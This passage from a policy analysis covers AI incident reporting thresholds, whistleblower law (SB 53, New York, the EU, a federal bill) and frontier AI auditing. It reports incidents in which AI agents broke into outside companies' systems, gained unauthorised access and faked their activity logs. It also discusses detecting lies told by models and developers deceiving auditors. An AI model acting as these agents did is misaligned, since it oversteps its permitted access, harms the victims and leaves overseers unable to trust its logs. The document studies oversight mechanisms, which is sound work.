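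The final step is to share the lessons, which can help other companies find incidents of their own. Anthropic searched its records and found three break-ins only after OpenAI had publicly described its own incident. If OpenAI had told only Cal OES, in confidence, Anthropic might have had to wait for the anonymised summary. SB 53 lets Cal OES pass reports to other parts of government, but it doesn't provide for warning other developers. Arnold and Llerena would let governments alert the public and vulnerable companies, for instance when an incident reveals a flaw in widely used software.

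A future federal reporting rule could leave California with even less information to share. California and New York can both let developers satisfy their state reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule. New York will still require a copy of each report, but California can accept a federal rule that doesn't require developers to send the state anything.

### How the public learned about the incidents of 2026

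California's reporting law brought none of these incidents to light:

| Incident | When it happened and who noticed | When it became public | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 2026; Hugging Face noticed at the time, and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face announced the attack, then OpenAI chose to disclose its role |
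| OpenAI's agents hijack a German website | May 2026 | September 2026 | Reuters reported it |
| Anthropic's models break into three companies | From April 2026; Anthropic noticed when it reviewed its records in July | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic chose to disclose it |
| Meta's models gain access to outside systems | During testing before release | By early August 2026 | Meta chose to disclose it |

The dates for Anthropic come from a July 2026 Anadolu Agency report. Mission Local notes that SB 53 didn't cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the one in Germany either.

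Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about the failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta only because the companies chose to reveal them. That is mostly right, although Hugging Face had already announced the attack on its systems when OpenAI came forward, and might eventually have traced the agents to OpenAI. Anthropic's case supports the argument better because, according to Freedman and Hadfield, nobody else was likely to find out.

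Outsiders can learn very little from a company's silence. In late July, KQED named Meta among several developers that had disclosed no such failures and warned that they might still have had some. Meta disclosed one within weeks.

A company that knows about an incident can still be slow to tell the people affected. In a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the access took place in June 2026 and OpenAI knew about it in August, but the Australian government learned of it only on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after OpenAI did. That delay is longer than New York's 72 hours or the EU's five days for a cybersecurity breach, and it would fit within California's 15 days only if OpenAI learned of the access on or after 26 August. Even a prompt report under SB 53 might not have helped, because it would have gone to Cal OES, and SB 53's reporting rules set no deadline for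 telling the victim.

### Where to set the threshold

A high threshold like California's spares companies paperwork and lets officials concentrate on a few serious cases. But a disaster that kills 50 people will be in the news anyway. As Arnold and Llerena point out, the government learns little more from a law that covers only such events.

New York considered a lower threshold. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, would have covered stolen weights, unauthorised use of a model, critical failures of a developer's controls, and models that autonomously did things no user had asked for. An incident would have had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if it caused no harm itself. The Hugging Face incident would have had a better chance of qualifying under this version, because nobody would have had to show that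 the agents deceived OpenAI.

The danger of a low threshold is that officials may overlook the important reports. Suppose that developers see 1,000 strange events a year, and that 10 of them are warnings of serious danger. An agency has 12 specialists who each work 220 days a year, and a proper investigation takes 10 days of one person's time. The agency can then investigate 264 reports a year. With invented figures for three possible thresholds, the results might be:

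| What companies must report | Reports | Serious warnings reported | Serious warnings investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only events that caused severe harm | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Thefts of weights and failures of important controls, even without harm | 200 | 8 | 8 |
| Every strange event | 1,000 | 10 | About 3, if the agency chooses at random |

The middle threshold works best here, but a low threshold could work better with good sorting. If specialists spent half a day on each of the 1,000 reports, they would still have time to investigate 214 properly. This would improve on the middle threshold if those 214 included at least nine of the ten serious warnings. A low threshold therefore makes sense only for an agency that is good at recognising which reports matter. OpenAI's decision to let its test continue after the June alert suggests that even experts close to the events can get this wrong.

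Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies file short reports on a wide range of events, including unexpected behavior, signs of advanced hacking or biological abilities, and security failures, and longer reports only on the most serious ones. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI has since asked the state to cover models still in training or testing when their conduct could breach another company's security and expose confidential information. That would also be a middle threshold, since it doesn't depend on injuries.

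### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning on to other airlines.

The United States set up an aviation reporting system in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and hazards in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, warns those who can fix the problem and makes the reports available for research. To encourage people to come forward, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and airlines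 must report accidents separately.

AI regulation has no close equivalent. SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential but doesn't cover near misses. The EU's code mentions them only as supporting data in a report on an actual serious incident.

A similar system for AI could collect reports of the events that companies now have most reason to keep quiet, such as an agent that briefly escaped its test environment without doing damage. But anonymity would be harder to protect. Any of thousands of pilots might have made the mistake described in a NASA report, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a few technical details could identify the one involved. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine several incidents in one anonymous report, which would help protect their identity but also remove details that other developers need.

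Waiving penalties for reported mistakes is also riskier in AI than in aviation. A pilot who reports a mistake has usually been in danger along with the passengers, so has a strong personal reason not to repeat it. An AI company may have put only outsiders at risk. If reporting a failure always protected the company from punishment, it could let the same failure happen again with few consequences. A regulator could limit the protection to a company's first report of a given problem, and withdraw it if the company failed to fix the cause.

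## Employees who report problems

Companies write their own safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports, so if a company leaves something out, officials will often learn of it only from someone who works there. An employee may know that a promised test never took place, that the results were worse than they appear in the published summary, or that managers decided a frightening event was too minor to report. For example, OpenAI's staff saw the alert about agents moving through the company's network weeks before anyone outside heard of the attack on Hugging Face.

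### Why ordinary whistleblower law misses much of this

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees in any industry who tell a government agency or a superior about something they reasonably believe to be illegal. It offers little protection to an engineer who thinks a new model could help someone make a pathogen, because releasing the model may be legal. *FLI Praises AI Whistleblowers While Calling for Stronger Protections and Regulation* (Aguirre, 2024) argued that this gap left AI employees unable to speak out safely.

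Federal law has similar gaps. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public only when they come from government employees. Private employees have to rely on separate laws about particular kinds of wrongdoing. For example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids publicly traded companies from retaliating against staff who report certain kinds of fraud, according to the National Law Review. That usually would not protect a researcher who warns that a model may be deceiving its developer, because the warning would not be a report of fraud.

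Disclosure laws narrow the gap indirectly. SB 53 made it illegal for a large developer to break its own safety framework or fail to report a critical safety incident, so an employee who reveals either is now reporting a violation of law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that section 1102.5 therefore protects any employee who does so, whatever their job. But if a framework makes very few commitments, employees will have very few violations of it to report.

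### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, promising not to criticise the company. William Saunders, a researcher who resigned that February, later told a Senate hearing that anyone who refused would lose all their equity, the San Francisco Public Press reports. The agreement also forbade those who signed it to reveal that they had, so outsiders could not tell whether a silent former employee had no criticisms or had agreed not to voice them.

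Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote the transparency proposal with Dean Ball, refused to sign OpenAI's agreement. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly two million dollars. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them.

The "Right to Warn" letter followed on 4 June. Its thirteen signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* reports that they asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, and support a culture of open criticism. The signatories also asked them not to punish people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

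The signatories accepted that employees should avoid revealing secrets unnecessarily. They also accepted that once a company had an adequate process for raising concerns anonymously with its board, regulators and an independent expert body, employees should try that first. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and question sessions with the board, and that it had to protect its technology from hostile countries.

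SB 53 has since adopted part of this list. It requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and bans contracts that stop certain employees from reporting dangers to the authorities. It doesn't protect public criticism, and the San Francisco Public Press notes that it doesn't address taking back equity. Taking equity from someone for a protected report to the Attorney General would probably count as retaliation, but offering equity in return for public silence might not.

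### How SB 53's protection works

SB 53 added a separate chapter to the Labor Code to cover reports of dangers that may break no law. It protects only *covered employees*, those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI expects that courts may have to decide who these are. The term could be read to cover only safety staff who work on catastrophic risk, or to include everyone in information security as well, because the chapter counts theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if it causes only a loss of property. An engineer in another department who happens to discover a danger may not qualify under either reading. Contractors don't qualify, although companies often hire them to look for dangerous behavior in models.

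According to the text on FindLaw, a covered employee may report that the developer has violated SB 53, or that a catastrophic risk from its work puts public health or safety in "specific and substantial danger". The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this but doesn't have to be right.

SB 53's wording does not limit protection to people who speak up after harm occurs, although a San Francisco Public Press comparison of whistleblower laws says it does. A danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk" can exist before anyone is hurt. The injury requirement is part of the definition of critical safety incidents, which in the whistleblower provisions mainly determines which employees are covered.

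The main limits on this protection come from the definition of catastrophic risk. Unless the company is also breaking the law, this chapter doesn't protect a covered employee for saying they expect a model to contribute to 40 deaths, to hundreds of deaths spread across separate incidents, or to a huge cyberattack that a human directs.

The chapter protects employees only if they report to certain people or agencies. Outside the company, they can go to the Attorney General, who runs a whistleblower hotline, or to any "federal authority", a term that may not include members of Congress. Inside, they can go to a superior or to another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Cal OES receives the companies' own incident reports but isn't on the list, so employees can safely go there only about violations of law. The chapter doesn't protect anyone who goes to a journalist,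 even when the danger is imminent.

The Attorney General may not be able to do much with an employee's warning. The Institute for Law & AI says the office has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. The office also needs staff who can understand a technical report and check whether it is true. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* reports that the office has announced it is hiring an AI expert. From 2027, the office must publish yearly summaries of whistleblower reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

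Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report problems internally and anonymously. The company has to update the employee every month on its investigation, and show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors every quarter, except that an officer or director accused in a report doesn't see it. This makes it harder for middle managers to suppress a warning, because the board will have it in writing.

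The reporting channel leaves employees exposed in two ways. They can use it in good faith, but the protection against retaliation requires reasonable cause. An employee with an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under the same chapter of the law if the company identified and punished them. The company may also find it easy to identify them. If only six people saw a test result, a report about it has six possible authors, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify which one wrote it.

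Companies rarely admit to retaliating against employees, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. Suppose a covered employee warns the Attorney General about a model and loses her job three weeks later, officially for poor performance. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons, and a doubtful performance review probably won't be enough.

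An employee who faces retaliation for reporting a problem can sue for damages, and if she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees. She can also ask for a temporary order, such as one that lets her keep her job while the case continues. The judge must consider whether her treatment would deter other covered employees from reporting problems, and the order stays in effect during an appeal. The state can fine the company at most 10,000 dollars for retaliation, compared with up to 1 million dollars for other violations of SB 53.

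In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. Even if she could prove that she was fired for objecting, SB 53's new chapter would probably not help her, because harm to children from a chatbot generally falls outside its definition of catastrophic risk.

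### The late amendments

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as all employees. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before the final votes, removed protection for most of these people and restricted what the rest could report. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Senator Wiener why, he said he could not recall the details. His office would not name the organisations involved.

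Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had backed an early draft, said that employees would now need a "crystal ball" to know whether a danger was large enough. That overstates what "reasonable cause" demands, but employees can't easily estimate how many people an unprecedented accident would kill, and a cautious one may keep quiet when their protection from being fired depends on that estimate. Wiener called protecting reports about legal practices a bold step, but the newspaper found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways already did this and also covered contractors.

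Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the compromise. He said that if too many people had these protections, more would use them unfairly against the companies, which also wanted to keep their trade secrets. This would be a strong argument against protecting leaks to the press, but it is weaker here because the bill protects only reports to officials and people inside the company, and the California Legislature exempted covered employees' reports from the public records law. A contractor who tests models for dangers already knows the secrets, so leaving her unprotected mainly makes her less likely to report to the Attorney General.

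### New York, Europe and Congress

New York left whistleblower protection out of the RAISE Act, but its general whistleblower law is broader than California's. It covers contractors and protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, without requiring a minimum number of deaths.

In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool through which people can report violations of the EU's AI Act anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with the officials who investigate. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general Whistleblower Directive has also protected people who report such violations. The directive covers contractors, job applicants, shareholders, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. The Institute for Law & AI considers covering relatives important in the San Francisco area, where both members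 of a couple often work in AI. The directive can also protect someone who goes public, for instance when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. But it protects reports about breaches of law, so an employee worried about a danger that the AI Act permits may have no claim. Most frontier developers' staff also work in the United States, where an EU directive can do little to stop an employer from firing them.

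The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover those employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. LegisLetter's *S. 1792* says that they could report to Congress or the Justice Department, and that anyone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double the lost pay. The bill would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses to keep these disputes out of court.

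| | Who has protection | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, general law | All employees | Violations of law, including SB 53 | In force |
| California, SB 53's own chapter | Covered employees | Dangers from catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, general law | Employees and contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | In force |
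| EU directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others | Violations of the AI Act | In force for such reports since August 2026 |
| Federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses; violations of federal law; failure to deal with specific dangers | Not passed |

Twenty-two organisations wrote in support of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defense bill in June 2026. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in November, and if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Anthropic has circulated a rival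 bill that also protects whistleblowers, but Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) warns that it would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting. Without those laws, employees might have fewer violations to report, even though they would be better protected when reporting them.

### Whether protection and rewards work

The best-known evidence on whistleblowers concerns financial fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, filtered out weak cases, and traced who first exposed each fraud. Employees exposed 17 percent, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator responsible for policing securities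 fraud.

Among the employees who reported problems and whose names became known, 82 percent said that they were afterward fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities.

Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can receive a share of the money the government recovers. This matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care but only 14 percent elsewhere, and Dyck, Morse and Zingales found no sign that the rewards had led to more frivolous lawsuits. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, since health care may differ from other industries in other ways. The study also covered only frauds that were caught. Fraud was already illegal and left records of payments, whereas an employee of an AI company may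 have to persuade an official that something is likely to happen.

Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers rewards, and copying an existing reward scheme into SB 53 would achieve little. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects, but only in cases with penalties above one million dollars. The penalty for a single violation of SB 53 can't exceed that amount. Even without the minimum, the largest reward for exposing one violation would be 300,000 dollars, far less than the equity Kokotajlo risked. Under the AI Act, the same percentages of a 600 million euro fine would come to between 60 and 180 million euros, enough to make up for a lost career but perhaps also enough to tempt people to exaggerate.

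### What companies publish and what departing staff reveal

Most whistleblowers try their own company first, including about three-quarters of those who have received SEC rewards, so internal procedures are important. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only one of six leading AI companies that had published its whistleblowing policy, which it did after the controversy over its exit agreements. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral among those that had not. None of the major companies published how many reports they received or what happened to those reports. SB 53 now requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, but not to publish their whistleblowing policies, so job applicants can't compare them.

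Public resignations give outsiders some information about problems inside AI companies, though they vary in how much they reveal. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI, wrote when he left in May 2024 that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of its computing power less than a year before, so reporters had a specific claim to check. When Mrinank Sharma left an Anthropic safety team in February 2026, his public letter warned that the world was in peril and described pressure to set aside important values, but it identified no test, model or decision, so the public learned little about what he had seen.

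Even a vague resignation can put pressure on a company. Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies is a real job now*, argues that AI companies fear their staff will come to see them as the "bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. That fear gives scarce researchers a good deal of influence, but it gives much less to a contractor the company can replace in a week.

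### Secrets, false alarms and trust

Companies have legitimate secrets, but they and their employees sometimes disagree about what should be secret. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said he had shared a document about preparing for advanced AI with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive from it. Confidential reports to a regulator avoid most such disputes, if the regulator can keep the information safe.

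Employees also make mistakes, particularly when they see only part of a project. Someone who finds a model copying its own weights may not know that colleagues set up the situation as a test. One conversation inside the company can settle the matter, whereas officials may spend weeks on it if the employee goes straight to the Attorney General. SB 53 doesn't require employees to report to the company first. Such a requirement would be risky, because a company that hears of a complaint early can hide evidence or look for the person who made it.

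Frequent internal reports aren't necessarily a sign of trouble. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied internal hotline data from more than a thousand American companies and found that those with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. This may be partly because well-run companies encourage people to speak up, so adding a hotline to a badly run company might not help it much.

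A company that stops trusting its staff could limit test results to a handful of people or discourage engineers from putting doubts in writing. Both measures would reduce leaks, but they would also leave fewer employees able to notice a danger and make it easier to identify anyone who reported one.

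## Outside auditors and evaluators

If an employee reports that a promised test never took place, officials have only one person's word for it. An auditor can ask the company for the test records and, if they look doubtful, run the test again.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give auditors two jobs. The first is to verify a company's claims about safety and security, such as a claim that it tested a model in a certain way. The second is to judge the company's systems and practices against a standard, which may be a law, good industry practice or the company's own policy. Both jobs require information that isn't public. A company can show an auditor in confidence what it left out of its system card, and the auditor can publish a conclusion.

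Auditors should also find it easier to be frank. A company's own safety team may face pressure to narrow its tests or approve a model in time for a launch, and colleagues who work closely together can talk themselves out of their doubts.

Brundage and his 47 co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models. These staff know from experience what companies withhold, but their organisations would gain work and influence if audits became normal.

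### Testing a model, checking a company and investigating an incident

"Audit" can mean several kinds of work, but most outside work so far has been model testing. In June 2026, for example, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI answered a questionnaire and gave METR access to the final model, to a version without the usual safeguards, and to the model's raw chain of thought. Tests like this help show what a model can do, but not whether the company follows its own rules. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations "conducted on frontier models", which leaves out the company's conduct.

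Checking a company's practices means examining how it makes decisions. METR (2025) did a small part of this before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Because a criminal could retrain such a model to make it more dangerous, OpenAI tried doing so itself to see whether the model would cross the thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. METR reviewed OpenAI's method and made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI set guidelines on which recommendations were in scope. A fuller check would include reading records of release decisions and asking staff whether the company follows its written procedures.

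OpenAI had the right to approve METR's public account of both projects, as METR disclosed at the top of each.

Incident investigators reconstruct what happened from logs, transcripts and interviews. They can find failures that nobody thought to test for, but they start only after something has gone wrong.

It matters which of these an auditor has done, because a correct finding about one part of a company can mislead people about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*. An auditor may test the best-protected model on sale while a riskier version runs inside the company. The company may loosen a filter the day after the audit ends. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may still help with them when software breaks the job into small steps. A product can be very secure while the model's weights sit on a poorly protected server. The Hugging Face attack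 fits this pattern. The agents ran inside OpenAI without the filters in its products, so an auditor who examined only those products that week could have given them a good report.

### Six days at OpenAI

Three researchers, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices. Theirs was the only outside investigation, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). The investigation covered seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers couldn't question the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public.

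The visit was planned for two days. Reuters reports that it grew to six days over three visits after the researchers noticed gaps in the data, and that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Under the original plan, they would have written their report from a less complete record.

Working eight-hour days for six days, the three researchers would have had only about seven minutes for each of the roughly 1,200 agents. They therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", Mother Jones reports. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterward that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

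The investigation still produced evidence missing from OpenAI's first statement, for example that the agents had faked their activity logs. The researchers also praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

But people who spend a few days reading transcripts can't be sure they have all of them. These researchers also couldn't test their explanations by rerunning the main model, and they had no mandate to look for other incidents. In November, California's Attorney General alleged in a lawsuit that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

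METR and Redwood said they had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and that apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. They also admitted that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had influenced some of their decisions about what to write and redact.

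### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who has spent three weeks querying a model and one who has spent three years inside the company may both write that they found no serious problems. To help readers tell the difference, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can establish | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
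| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to models' internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions; interviews across the company | Negligence, selective reporting of good results and broken procedures in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
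| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; power to examine any system or decision and to read internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that involves tampered monitoring, tampered hardware or several parties working together | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; checks on hardware; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

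At AAL-1, auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them about the things they can't see. After three weeks of testing, they might conclude that they found no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but they could infer little from that about a version they never saw.

At AAL-2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests to check that it ran them as described. The more tests they repeat, the more likely they are to catch a misreported one. Suppose a company has run 100 tests and misreported five. An auditor who repeats ten of them, chosen at random, has about a 42 percent chance of including at least one of the five. Repeating 30 raises the chance to about 84 percent. If the company can guess which tests the auditor will choose, the chance may be close to zero.

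The two highest levels are for situations in which nobody can assume the company is honest. At AAL-3, auditors would track how the company uses its computing power, because a large amount of unexplained use might indicate a training run it hadn't mentioned. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think it may one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

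They recommended AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced. In January 2026, they counted METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 if heavy investment began immediately.

The cost estimates are very uncertain, but even if they are several times too low, a large frontier developer could afford an audit. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would equal 0.2 percent of $500 million, the revenue threshold for that category. Finding enough skilled auditors and persuading companies to give them access will probably be harder than paying them.

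Audits also go out of date. A company's management and safety culture change slowly enough that a yearly review is sufficient, but a new release or a serious incident calls for a new review, and filters and settings can change from one day to the next. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically once an important assumption no longer holds.

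### What access, data and computing power buy

Companies resist giving auditors deep access to their models because it could expose trade secrets and private data. Goyal and colleagues tested how much that access helps, and whether an auditor without it can compensate by asking more questions or using more computing power. They built small neural networks to act as auditors and varied each auditor's size, what it could see, and how many answers it could study.

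In one task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treats two groups of people. Seeing inside the model reduced the error by at most three percentage points, while asking more questions reduced it by four to ten points when the auditing network was large enough to use the answers. This makes sense because unfair treatment shows up in a model's outputs.

Access mattered much more when the developer was cheating. In this task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different question from the one the auditor had asked. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. An auditor that saw only the model's final answers scored about 0.5, no matter how many it studied. Access to the model's confidence scores and internal layers raised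 the average to about 0.69. A company that wanted to hide something would therefore have good reason to let auditors ask unlimited questions but deny them access to those scores and layers.

The last task was to detect lies told by four large language models. Here a little access went a long way:

| What the auditor had | Score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 answers, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 answers, one internal layer | 0.92 |
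| 3,000 answers, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, so a company and an auditor who disagree about access might agree on access to a single layer. That would be a poor compromise for at least one of the four models, Mistral, where deeper layers kept improving the results.

The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lie that weren't in their training data. With the most data and access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Training on more data often lowered scores on new kinds of lie, perhaps because the detectors had learned the peculiarities of one kind. Someone auditing a new model can't know what kind of lie to expect, so 0.67 is the more realistic estimate of how well the detectors would work in practice.

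The first two tasks used tiny models built for the purpose, and the third used standard test data on models of up to 72 billion parameters, so the figures won't carry over directly to a frontier system. Goyal and colleagues also didn't test other kinds of access, such as reading internal documents. Auditors can't learn from a model whether managers overruled the safety team, however many questions they ask it.

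One problem with deep access is that a company will grant it only to a few people it trusts. Goyal and colleagues describe a range of arrangements, from a few embedded evaluators who see a great deal to many outside auditors who see less but are more independent.

### When the company chooses and pays

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed after accounting frauds their auditors had failed to stop. They also warn about auditors who earn most of their money from a few large clients. That danger is greater in AI because only a handful of companies train frontier models. An audit firm that earned all its income in equal shares from five of them would lose a fifth of it if one left.

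Refusing payment removes only part of the pressure on evaluators. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no money for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. A company that dislikes a report can still decline to invite METR back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood's admission about the Hugging Face report is direct evidence of this. Neither took a fee for such work, and they had said openly that OpenAI was redacting their report.

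The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from factories. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, many polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year experiment with this system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a reformed version. For these plants, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

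Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain by honest error.

Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Some of them were also auditing other plants under the old rules and reported less truthfully there, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. In response, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which is modest compared with the usual differences between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

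The lesson about incentives should transfer well, because AI auditors also want to be hired again, but the remedy is harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second team could measure emissions from the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. There is no agreed way to measure most severe risks from AI, and two competent teams may get different results from the same model because one is better at drawing out its abilities. Random assignment also works best when many auditors can do the same job. An AI company whose main risk is hacking might be assigned a biology specialist, and each new team given access adds to the risk of a leak.

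A regulator could avoid some of this by re-checking only the repeatable parts of an audit, such as whether a test took place, whether the published score matches the logs, and whether the right person approved the release. It could also choose the auditor from a short list of qualified firms and pay it from a fund that all the developers pay into. The experiment doesn't show which of these changes matters most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced most of them together. Honest reports also wouldn't have much effect by themselves. Plants in Gujarat had reason to fear them because the regulator could fine heavy polluters or shut them down.

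### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access", and OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

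The companies soon began to add conditions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published seven principles for assessors on 22 September, one of which would give a company time to fix problems before anyone disclosed them. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, but harder to justify if the finding is that the company broke a promise, since the public gains nothing from waiting.

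In an open letter, evaluators asked for minimum conditions: independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

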